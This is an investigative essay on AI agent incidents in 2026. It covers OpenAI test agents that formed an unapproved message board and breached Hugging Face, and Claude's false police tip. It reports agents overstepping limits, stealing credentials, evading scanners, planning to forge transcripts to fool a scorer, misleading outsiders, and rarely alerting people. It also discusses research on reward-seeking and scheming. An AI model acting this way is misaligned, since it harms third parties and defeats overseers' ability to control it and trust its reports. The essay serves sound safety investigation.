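Experiments in which the researchers arrange contact between agents can show how the agents use it. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported on eight simulations by Emergence AI, a company that develops AI for businesses. The simulations tested how leading models handle cybersecurity threats, and the agents easily teamed up to get around their restrictions. This is evidence that agents may use contact to evade rules. But Emergence built the settings in which the agents met, so the result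 would be evidence of an unapproved channel only if the agents had made one that the simulation did not supply.

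## Establishing that no human directed the action

Emergence's researchers arranged for their agents to meet but did not write their messages. Most incidents with AI agents similarly combine human and agent decisions. Somebody built the agent, gave it a task and paid for its computing time, and an investigator has to work out how much of the harmful act people asked for, allowed or knew about.

### Four degrees of human involvement

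| Degree | What people did | Records that would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Asked for the act, or for something that plainly includes it | Instructions, and anything staff sent to the agents during the run | Spies choosing the targets that Claude attacked in 2025 |
| Enabled | Created the conditions for the act without asking for it | Test design, settings, a list of the safeguards that were off | Claude's hacking tests that were online by mistake |
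| Noticed but not stopped | Learned of the act and let it continue | Alerts, incident tickets, dated staff messages | OpenAI agents' use of the message board in June 2026 |
| Unknown to anyone | Found out only afterwards | The date of discovery, and no earlier trace in staff records | A false police tip that Claude sent in July 2026 |

An act can belong in more than one row. For example, OpenAI's test setup enabled the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Only an order contradicts the claim that no human directed the act, but the other degrees matter a great deal in deciding who is to blame.

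Reports often use "autonomous" for everything in the table except an order, because in all those cases no person chose the agent's steps. The word can also cover an order. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", before it knew whose system this was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the claim. Both statements were about how the attack was carried out, and would have been equally true if a criminal had given the agent a target and left it to run unattended.

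Network defenders have little reason to care whether a human or a model directed an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* described the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", as what was new, and recommended the same defences either way. But the distinction matters when judging whether the incident was a warning about AI, because a criminal's successful use of an AI tool is evidence of a different danger from an AI acting without human direction.

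The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stated flatly on 27 July, "No human directed the attack." That now looks right, but it was premature because nobody outside OpenAI had yet published an account of the agents' instructions. The statement rested largely on what OpenAI had said about itself.

### Whose agents they were

Hugging Face could see the attacker's commands but not the instructions behind them. It thought the software resembled a security research framework, and supposed that the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, and both implied that a person was deliberately using a model to attack. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face revised its account several times as evidence came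 in, and on 30 July corrected what it had written about third parties.

Three matches connected the attack to OpenAI on 20 July. The stolen credentials are the weakest evidence, because the agents had left stolen material in places that strangers could open, including public Hugging Face repositories. The shared storage account is only slightly stronger, because OpenAI found that the agents had taken the account's login from a public archive of pasted text, so somebody else could have been using it too. The network name of OpenAI's internal Artifactory service is the strongest, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it.

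The transcripts add a fourth match. Hugging Face cut off its attacker on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents noticed that day that their Hugging Face keys no longer worked. Together with the agents' own record of carrying out the attack, this leaves no serious doubt about where the attack came from.

None of this shows who wanted the attack. The same four matches would have appeared if an OpenAI employee had ordered it or if an intruder had taken control of the agents. To rule out those possibilities, an investigator has to trace the idea of attacking Hugging Face to its source.

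Agents on the message board were already asking for public test material from Hugging Face on 8 July. At about 08:00 the next day, the agent that had founded the main board came across a Hugging Face dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, the test related to ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader. According to Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase of its reasoning, the agent wondered whether anyone on the board had Hugging Face credentials. It then posted about this.

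An agent called 38148c took up the search and found working credentials on 10 July. Another agent, MARB051, had probably assigned it the work. The next morning 38148c found the first way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and a third agent reproduced it. MARB051 then dropped its earlier project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

An agent took each step in this chain, and the agents' reasoning explains most of the steps. The chain has weak points, because the investigators described the founder's role as their understanding and inferred MARB051's assignment from one remark in 38148c's reasoning.

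A person could have posted on the board, since anyone who reached it could write under any name. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in their records, but with a sample of that size, people could still have written a few thousand of the 70,000. They could also trace the particular messages that turned the group towards Hugging Face, which is more useful evidence.

OpenAI also says that only a few of its staff used the internal research model, so an investigator would have few people to question. No one has published a log of what those people did between 7 and 13 July. Such a log would be the most direct evidence that nobody intervened, and without it the conclusion depends on the transcripts and OpenAI's word. The case is still fairly strong, because a secret human instigator would have had to plant the idea without leaving a trace in the reasoning of the agents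 that took it up.

### What the agents were told

An ExploitGym agent has to attack a program on a separate machine, and passes by retrieving a hidden piece of data from it. Under the instructions that Wijk and colleagues described, each agent could use only one specified flaw in that program and would fail if it used another. The attack on Hugging Face had a different target and used different flaws. People supplied only its ultimate purpose, which was to pass the test.

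OpenAI's first public statement described the test more loosely, as one that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI was describing the test's aim and the investigators were describing its wording. But anyone arguing that the agents did roughly what they were told would start from OpenAI's sentence. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the prompt.

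In its hacking tests, Anthropic gave Claude broader instructions than OpenAI's agents received, and those instructions prescribed no method. More of what Claude did fell within the request, so the claim that no human directed the action is stronger for OpenAI's agents than for Claude.

OpenAI had also removed several safeguards that its customers' agents work under:

- Filters that block high-risk hacking were off, and the models were less inclined to refuse such work.
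- The agents ran with short, generic background instructions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm.
- Nothing like Codex's "auto-review" was in place. In that mode a second model checks commands that need special permissions, and then blocks the risky ones or asks the user.

These gaps help explain why nothing stopped the agents, but none of them gave the agents a target. The missing background instructions come closest to direction, since OpenAI left out advice that might have restrained the agents. But leaving out advice is different from giving permission, and the task's own instructions contained a restriction.

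Orders from other agents make it harder to establish that no human directed the action. About a quarter of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour cited an assignment or a division of labour. Wijk and colleagues noted that agents may have taken such requests for instructions, and one researcher added that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents. An investigator should count an agent's request as human direction only if the chain of orders leads back to a person. In this incident it led back to agents such as the board's main organiser, which had appointed itself.

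People set these events in motion, as Cris Thomas of Semgrep objected. OpenAI trained a model for persistence, asked it to hack without the usual safeguards, and gave some agents enough computing time to run for days. It also unintentionally gave many of them tasks that they could not solve as intended. It restarted the tests two days after finding an administrator-level break-in on its own network. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly calls "model-only explanations weak" because security, tools, identity and context all surround the model.

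This is a good argument about causes and blame, but nobody asked for an attack on a third party. Suppose a company hires a security tester to break into one of its servers through a specific weakness. The tester finds this impossible and breaks into a supplier's network to look for hints. The company may be at fault for hiring this tester or failing to supervise the work, but few people would say it ordered the second break-in.

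The argument would change if the full prompt turned out to invite agents to use any means or any system they could reach, because OpenAI's request would then arguably have covered Hugging Face. The investigators' description makes such a prompt unlikely.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and to the use of Artifactory as what OpenAI called "an improvised message board and a network pivot" (a stepping stone to other machines). The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

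Two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, people at OpenAI knew that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and using it to move around the network. They apparently did not yet know that agents had created administrator accounts the night before, since responders found evidence of the accounts only on 5 July.

Responders identified the board about a week before OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI says that at the time of the repair, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of how much the communication mattered. If this account is right, the people deciding whether to restart the tests lacked information that others in the company already had.

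The activity in June was noticed but not stopped. This was not direction, because the decision to let the run continue did not change what the agents were told. Tolerating an act would amount to directing it only if someone knew about that particular act and let it continue because they wanted the result. Nothing published suggests that this happened with Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link the activity there to its agents until a week after their last action.

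What staff knew undermines the idea that the danger was undetected. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim was made with hindsight about a known incident, so it is weak evidence of what the system would catch next time, but it suggests that no comparable system was monitoring these agents in July.

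One could also object that a channel is not really "unapproved" if staff know about it and leave it alone. This objection has some force for the June board but less for the 8 July board, which agents created after responders had revoked their credentials and replaced the service.

OpenAI's internal messages from those weeks could still change this assessment. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A message showing that someone saw the agents attacking Hugging Face and let them continue would move the attack itself into the "noticed" row, while the "ordered" row would require evidence that someone asked for it.

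### Cases with people behind the agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. But people had chosen the targets, and they got Claude to help by telling it that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests.

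A victim of that campaign could have found logs much like Hugging Face's, showing a rapid attack with little sign of a human operator. The share of the work an agent does is therefore poor evidence of whether a human directed it. Given what it could see, Hugging Face reasonably suspected at first that someone was deliberately using a model against it.

People could also pass for agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Posts in which agents seemed to plot together or start religions attracted wide attention. The security company Wiz then found that the site could not distinguish agents from people posting through a simple script, and that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents. Many of the posts may have been the agents' own work, but readers could not tell from a post alone. OpenAI's message board had the same weakness, so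 it matters a great deal that investigators could match its messages to transcripts.

A third case is harder to classify. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied asking for the post, but had given the agent a personality description that encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down.

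If the operator was telling the truth, a person enabled the attack without ordering it. But the operator held the records and had a reason to deny involvement. OpenAI was in a similar position in July, but its denial deserves more trust, mainly because the company let outsiders read the transcripts.

### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models during tests. The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reported that the model indicated it might have information about one of the killings, although it had none.

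Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip and the instructions. In the tip, Claude claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or making destructive submissions, but not from sending forms.

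Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) implies in its headline that the model disobeyed. That depends on whether a false statement to police counts as destructive, which is arguable. It is clearer that nobody asked Claude to invent a witness. But "undirected" means less here than in the July case, because the test required the model to make up its own tasks, so people had asked it to act without specifying how.

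The tip is also evidence for only one of the three parts of the claim about agents. Claude used a public form, so it didn't circumvent any technical controls, and no other agent was involved.

Some other cases in the report look more like a model defying a restriction. According to ABC News, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) mentions visa forms, probably from the same case. Bot Mutiny adds that Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

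The police tip is an example of an act nobody knew about. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown, 72 days after the model sent it. The transcript had existed all along, but Anthropic's July search covered its cybersecurity tests, and this was an ordinary web-browsing exercise. Developers can easily miss misconduct of a kind they aren't searching for.

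Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip, and the police then found it in their own records. The incident is therefore independently confirmed, unlike many such disclosures. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

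Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reported that the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents. Such a rule could have shortened the nine days Anthropic took to call the police after its discovery, but not the 72 days before anyone looked.

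## Establishing why the agents acted as they did

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to persistence. Persistence describes what the models did but doesn't explain why they did it. An agent may persist because it wants a passing score, because training has made persistence a habit, or because it has some hidden goal. Logs don't record motives directly, so an investigator has to work out what each explanation predicts and check those predictions against the records.

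| Account | What the records should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about the instructions | Agents treating the attack as part of their task | Agents writing that it is outside their task, then carrying on |
| Belief that nothing was real | Agents calling Hugging Face a replica or part of the exercise | Agents calling it real and worrying about the people affected |
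| Reward hacking | Interest in whatever might affect the score, and little in anything else | Agents giving up their own chance of passing |
| Habits learned in training | The same behaviour during training, growing as training rewarded it | No trace of it in training |
| Influence of other agents | Agents joining soon after reading messages, whatever their own task | Agents that never saw the board attacking just as often |
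| Scheming | Deception aimed at people, in pursuit of a goal beyond the task | Open reasoning, and little interest in what people would notice |

Several of these accounts can be true together. Training may have taught the agents to cheat, they may have targeted Hugging Face in the hope of getting a passing score, and messages from other agents may explain why hundreds joined within hours. It is harder to determine whether only scheming would explain any of the remaining behavior.

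### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, roughly 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. The analysts tagged every motive they detected, so most agents have several tags.

| Motive detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
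| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

These counts are rough because the investigators had no time to check the tags closely. Agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from those that began the attack or joined later. The categories overlap heavily. The top two tags applied to 97 and 89 agents, so at least 86 agents must have had both.

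The analysts also judged each agent's main motive. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its source code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' runs, though the investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The two reports emphasise different motives. OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents cared more about learning how to trick the scorer. The difference matters because looking up an answer is ordinary cheating, whereas studying a scorer in order to deceive it is closer to what people fear from scheming.

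The agents' actions fit the investigators' account better. If the agents had only wanted answers, they could have stopped days before the attack, when they could already derive them. But an agent that had seen its own answer considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to check how it had found the answer. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own answers. Obedience to the instructions doesn't explain this either, because the agents were looking for a way to fake the permitted method.

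Many agents had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face would help. The agent that first ran commands on one of Hugging Face's workers hoped that hidden logs from earlier runs might contain something new. The main organiser hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to exploit, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection. An agent that was reward hacking would be expected to lose interest at that point, but the organiser's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

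Reward hacking less easily explains why agents helped one another. They usually shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none that tried to get others to do its work while contributing nothing. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early for the sake of an experiment. It reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", since it had seen its answer. By that reasoning it gave up little, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to stop early. Some agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score for the whole group.

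Only 21 of the 100 agents were tagged as joining the attack to help peers, but the tag doesn't measure how often an agent helped. The tags also understate the influence of other agents. Most agents on the board at the time turned to the attack within hours of one message, yet only a quarter of the 100 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. An agent can join because of a message and still write that it wants the scorer's code, so its stated reason shows what it hoped to gain but may omit what prompted it to join.

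### What the agents knew

Confusion about the instructions explains little of the agents' behavior. In the small sample of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for such confusion, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents that wrote such passages had not misunderstood the task, though some agents outside the sample may have.

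A few agents acted on their doubts. One concluded that another agent was probably responsible for some malicious datasets and decided not to get involved. Another discovered it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. The investigators found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did.

The idea that the agents thought they were in a simulation is also poorly supported, though nobody has published a count of how many considered it. One agent called its find a "massive real HF security breach artifact", and another worried about emailing a "real researcher". Anthropic's reruns showed that a model's claim to be in a simulation can be a convenient excuse. The July statements are more credible than such a claim because they made the agents' conduct harder to excuse.

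Agents almost never considered alerting a person. The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that did, less than 0.5% of the total, and none of them went on to alert anyone. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user", because no person was present in its session, and it did not look for another way to alert someone. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

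This count could be too low, because the investigators did not measure how many cases the search missed. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of motive, since a scheming agent and an agent that cared only about its task would both keep quiet. The silence is mainly evidence against the idea that the agents meant well and were merely confused, because an agent that meant well had plenty to report.

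### Concealment from checks and from people

The agents often tried to deceive automated systems. They practised fooling the scorer by forging outputs in their own transcripts. They also tried to get past security checks at both companies. One agent disguised a stolen login after a scanner rejected files containing it. In the examples the investigators saw, agents mostly dealt with whatever check blocked their next step and made no broader effort to hide the attack.

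Deception aimed at people was much rarer, and the clearest cases targeted outsiders. One agent requested access to a dataset through one stolen account rather than another because the account looked more established and so more likely to win approval. Other agents gave malicious uploads harmless-sounding descriptions. One agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had what it wanted, partly so that nobody would fix the flaw.

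Wijk and colleagues searched for deception three times, first in 10 to 30 transcripts, then in about 285, and finally in the full set. OpenAI also reported "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The two findings are not fully independent, since the inquiry informed OpenAI's report. The results of such searches also depend heavily on their wording. In one search, at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

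Whether deceiving a scorer amounts to deceiving people is debatable. OpenAI runs these tests to learn what its models can do, so a successful fake would have misled its staff about the model's ability. But the agents reasoned about getting past the scorer, and hardly ever about what staff would believe. The published evidence does not show scheming under a strict definition, which requires deceiving the people in charge in pursuit of one's own goals. Some of it does qualify under a looser definition that counts any covert pursuit of an unwanted goal.

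### How far to trust the written reasoning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the chain of thought, and experiments have shown that models often leave out what influenced them. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe tests in which researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer. The hint frequently changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases. (A later passage of the same paper gives this as the share that failed to mention the hint, apparently by mistake.)

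Models can also leave their reasoning about graders out of what they write. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model on tasks designed to reveal whether they were trying to please their grader. The models wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, a model acted on the grader without writing about it. The paper also cites an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned a grader.

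These results weaken some of the July findings more than others. When an agent writes that Hugging Face is off limits and then attacks it, the agent clearly had that information, whatever else influenced its decision. Its stated reason for attacking is less certain, because that reason may not have caused the attack. The least certain finding is that agents rarely thought about deceiving people, because they could have thought about it without writing it down.

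The July agents may have been more candid than most. Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that models learn to keep their intentions out of their reasoning when developers monitor it to prevent cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the agents seemed unconcerned about a scorer reading theirs. In their transcripts, the agents planned in detail how to fake those same transcripts, which they would probably not have done if they had worried that their reasoning would give them away.

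### A test that does not rely on stated reasons

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found a way to measure one motive from behaviour alone. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developer intended act identically as long as the two agree, so the researchers make them disagree:

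1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies hold opposite beliefs.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

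If *f* is the behaviour and *R* the rate at which a copy shows it, the measure is the difference

*R*(grader wants *f*, other authority does not) − *R*(other authority wants *f*, grader does not).

A positive difference means the model sides with its grader. The researchers usually convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

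Researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one particular authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the correct authority every time. They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

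| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The 9% is more revealing because it shows that the model would usually be honest if it thought honesty would be rewarded. More training had made its honesty depend on that belief.

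The July agents went through half of such an experiment by accident. They held a false belief about their scorer and acted on it for days, passing up answers that the real scorer would have accepted. Nobody has run the other half, in which the same agents hold the opposite belief. If those agents submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone, reward-seeking would explain the attack very well.

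### What training had rewarded

To find where the behaviour came from, OpenAI had its systems review the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, mostly in mild forms such as finding answers on public websites.

Two of OpenAI's examples show how training can reinforce more serious behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the original and received a reward. In the other, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but its tools couldn't do this. It explored its environment and discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed. The agent used that power to change the time and was again rewarded.

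In one run that fed into the internal research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Unapproved communication between agents did not become more common overall, but its more serious forms, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply from a low level.

This is good evidence for the habit account because it predates the attack and includes a mechanism. However, OpenAI designed the reviews afterward to look for what had happened in July. The reviews rely on the chain of thought, so a model that became more explicit about its probing would appear to probe more. Growing skill could also explain part of the rise, since a more capable agent finds more things to probe.

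GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, had shown a similar interest in scorers before. Højmark and colleagues report that in METR's pre-release evaluations, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

Researchers now study why such traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Working out what the grader will reward is one such strategy because, unlike a trick for one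 type of spreadsheet, it can earn rewards on every kind of task.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes the same idea more precise. In it, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety needed grows approximately as a power of the initial rarity. Real training may behave differently from this simplified model.

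Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on it and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it makes it risky to infer from o3 that the internal research model was a reward-seeker. OpenAI has not published the same test on the internal research model.

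### The criticism of research on scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts produced famous anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim and that much of the signing was a stream of requests for food with no grammar.

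The paper identifies four similar faults in work on scheming. This work relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of beliefs and desires that the results don't justify. One example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied about being blind. A researcher had suggested using the site and operated the web browser for the model. The paper does not deny that models might scheme, and calls for better evidence because the risk is serious.

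They make a similar point about experiments in which models appear to resist being shut down. A model told both to finish its task and to allow itself to be shut down has to disobey one of those instructions. Nobody would call a model dangerous for wavering between two desserts if it had to recommend one but had learned that the other was better.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025. They took a published experiment in which models had sabotaged a shutdown to finish maths problems, and added a clear statement that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models they tested then stopped resisting. This suggests that those models had been resolving a conflict between instructions and had no drive to preserve themselves.

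The July case meets some of these standards better than most laboratory work does. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the victim's logs confirm what they did. About 700 agents took part, so the case is more than a single anecdote. But the right denominator is unclear, and the choice greatly affects how inclined to attack these models appear. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them are known to have joined the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, the share was over 90%.

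The case is weakest on control conditions, because the inquiry had no comparable group of agents without the message board or without impossible tasks. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a well-known blackmail experiment because its designers had closed off every other way for the model to reach its goal. The impossible tasks put similar pressure on the agents, though OpenAI did this by accident.

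Terms such as "altruism" and "sacrifice" come partly from the agents' own reasoning. They can describe what agents did for one another, but they are poor evidence that the agents cared about one another. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes teams and sacrifice, so an agent in something like a team may use the same words.

The DeepMind test raises the more specific possibility that an agent read the July instruction to use only one flaw as a rule about scoring that did not cover other people's systems. Some agents did not read it that way, since they wrote that they had no authority over Hugging Face. But nobody has rerun the internal research model with an instruction that plainly forbids touching outside systems. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that such attacks become far rarer under its products' usual background instructions, which suggests that an explicit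 ban might have worked.

That would not show that the agents had been confused. An agent can know that something is unwanted and still do it unless someone expressly forbids it. In the shutdown experiment, the models had to choose between two orders. In July, no instruction required an attack on Hugging Face, and an agent with an impossible task could have obeyed by reporting that it had failed.

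### Whether the motive matters

One objection to investigating motive is that the harm does not depend on it. The agents took the same credentials and code from Hugging Face whether they wanted a passing score or had a malicious purpose, and the company had to do the same work to recover. Defenders can reasonably ignore motive when deciding what to block.

Summerfield and colleagues consider a related objection, that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to scheme. They agree that capability creates some risk, but think it is of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is right about compliant models, but the July agents were dangerous without any sign of a secret goal, because they spent days looking for ways around a restriction.

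The agents' motive matters more for deciding how to respond. Clearer instructions would fix confusion, and removing impossible tasks would take away much of the reason to cheat. A habit reinforced by training would probably persist despite both changes and reappear in other tasks. If the agents were scheming, even a successful fix would be hard to confirm, because they could behave well during tests.

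We cannot fully distinguish the last two cases from the July records. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing it. Under supervision, both kinds of model do whatever they believe the grader rewards, and they may behave differently only once the grader no longer has power over them. The July agents believed throughout that a scorer would judge them.

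## Testing which conditions produced the behaviour

An agent that cheats because its task is impossible should stop when it gets a task it can solve, and one that cheats because it is following other agents should stop when their messages disappear. Investigators can't separate these explanations using the July records, because the agents had impossible tasks, long runs, a message board and thin background instructions all at once. An investigator has to run experiments that change one condition at a time or, failing that, find groups of agents that differed in only one condition.

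### Rerunning an incident

The method has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as the behaviour, such as logging in to a system outside the sandbox.
2. Rerun the original situation many times without changing anything.
3. Change one thing and rerun it as many times again.
4. Compare the two rates, and publish the number of runs behind each.

Without reruns under unchanged conditions, almost any change looks effective. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one attempt at each of its 898 tasks with the target software's standard defences off, then reran only the solved tasks with the defences on. Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The defences probably explain most of this drop, but an agent that solves a hard task once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. An investigator who reruns only the runs that went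 wrong has the same problem, because some will go right by chance. Anthropic avoided this in the Opus 4.7 case by including unchanged replays. Attacks occurred in 69% of those, compared with 23% of replays with an added warning notice.

The measured rate also depends on where the rerun starts. A rerun from the beginning measures how often an agent misbehaves at all, while one from the middle, like Anthropic's, measures what the agent does once it is already in a tempting position. Starting from the middle usually gives a much higher rate.

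Message boards make it harder to count independent observations. One post on 11 July changed what hundreds of agents were doing, so the 1,200 agents on that board are closer to one observation than to 1,200. To measure a board's effect, a researcher would need to compare several separate groups of agents, some with a board and some without, treating each group as one observation.

| Change | What a sharp fall in the behaviour would suggest | Closest evidence from July |
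|---|---|---|
| Only solvable tasks | Impossible tasks drove it | Almost all tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had solved |
| Shorter runs | Time to explore drove it | Agents allowed more reasoning joined the board more often |
| No messages from other agents | Agents were following one another | Participation in the attack jumped after one post, but there was no comparison group |
| Production instructions and tools | The test set-up left out something that restrains the model | A preliminary experiment by OpenAI |
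| A different model | The internal research model's training mattered | GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the board joined the attack less often |

Only the evidence on production instructions comes from an experiment. The rest comes from comparing agents that happened to be in different situations.

### How many tasks were impossible

An ExploitGym task is impossible if nobody can use its specified flaw to run unauthorised code. Some flaws can only crash the program, but proving this for a particular flaw is hard. Wang and colleagues do not have a working attack for every task and acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible.

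| Figure | Tasks out of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved in all of the runs Wang and colleagues published | 659 | 73% |
| Impossible, by the ExploitGym authors' estimate | About 269 to 359 | 30% to 40% |
| Never solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests | 198 | 22% |

The estimate in the middle row comes from *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, which reports that the ExploitGym authors, asked by email, thought 60% to 70% of the tasks were solvable in the standard configuration. Wijk and colleagues give the same estimate as 30% to 40% impossible, but they link to that post, so their figure is not independent confirmation.

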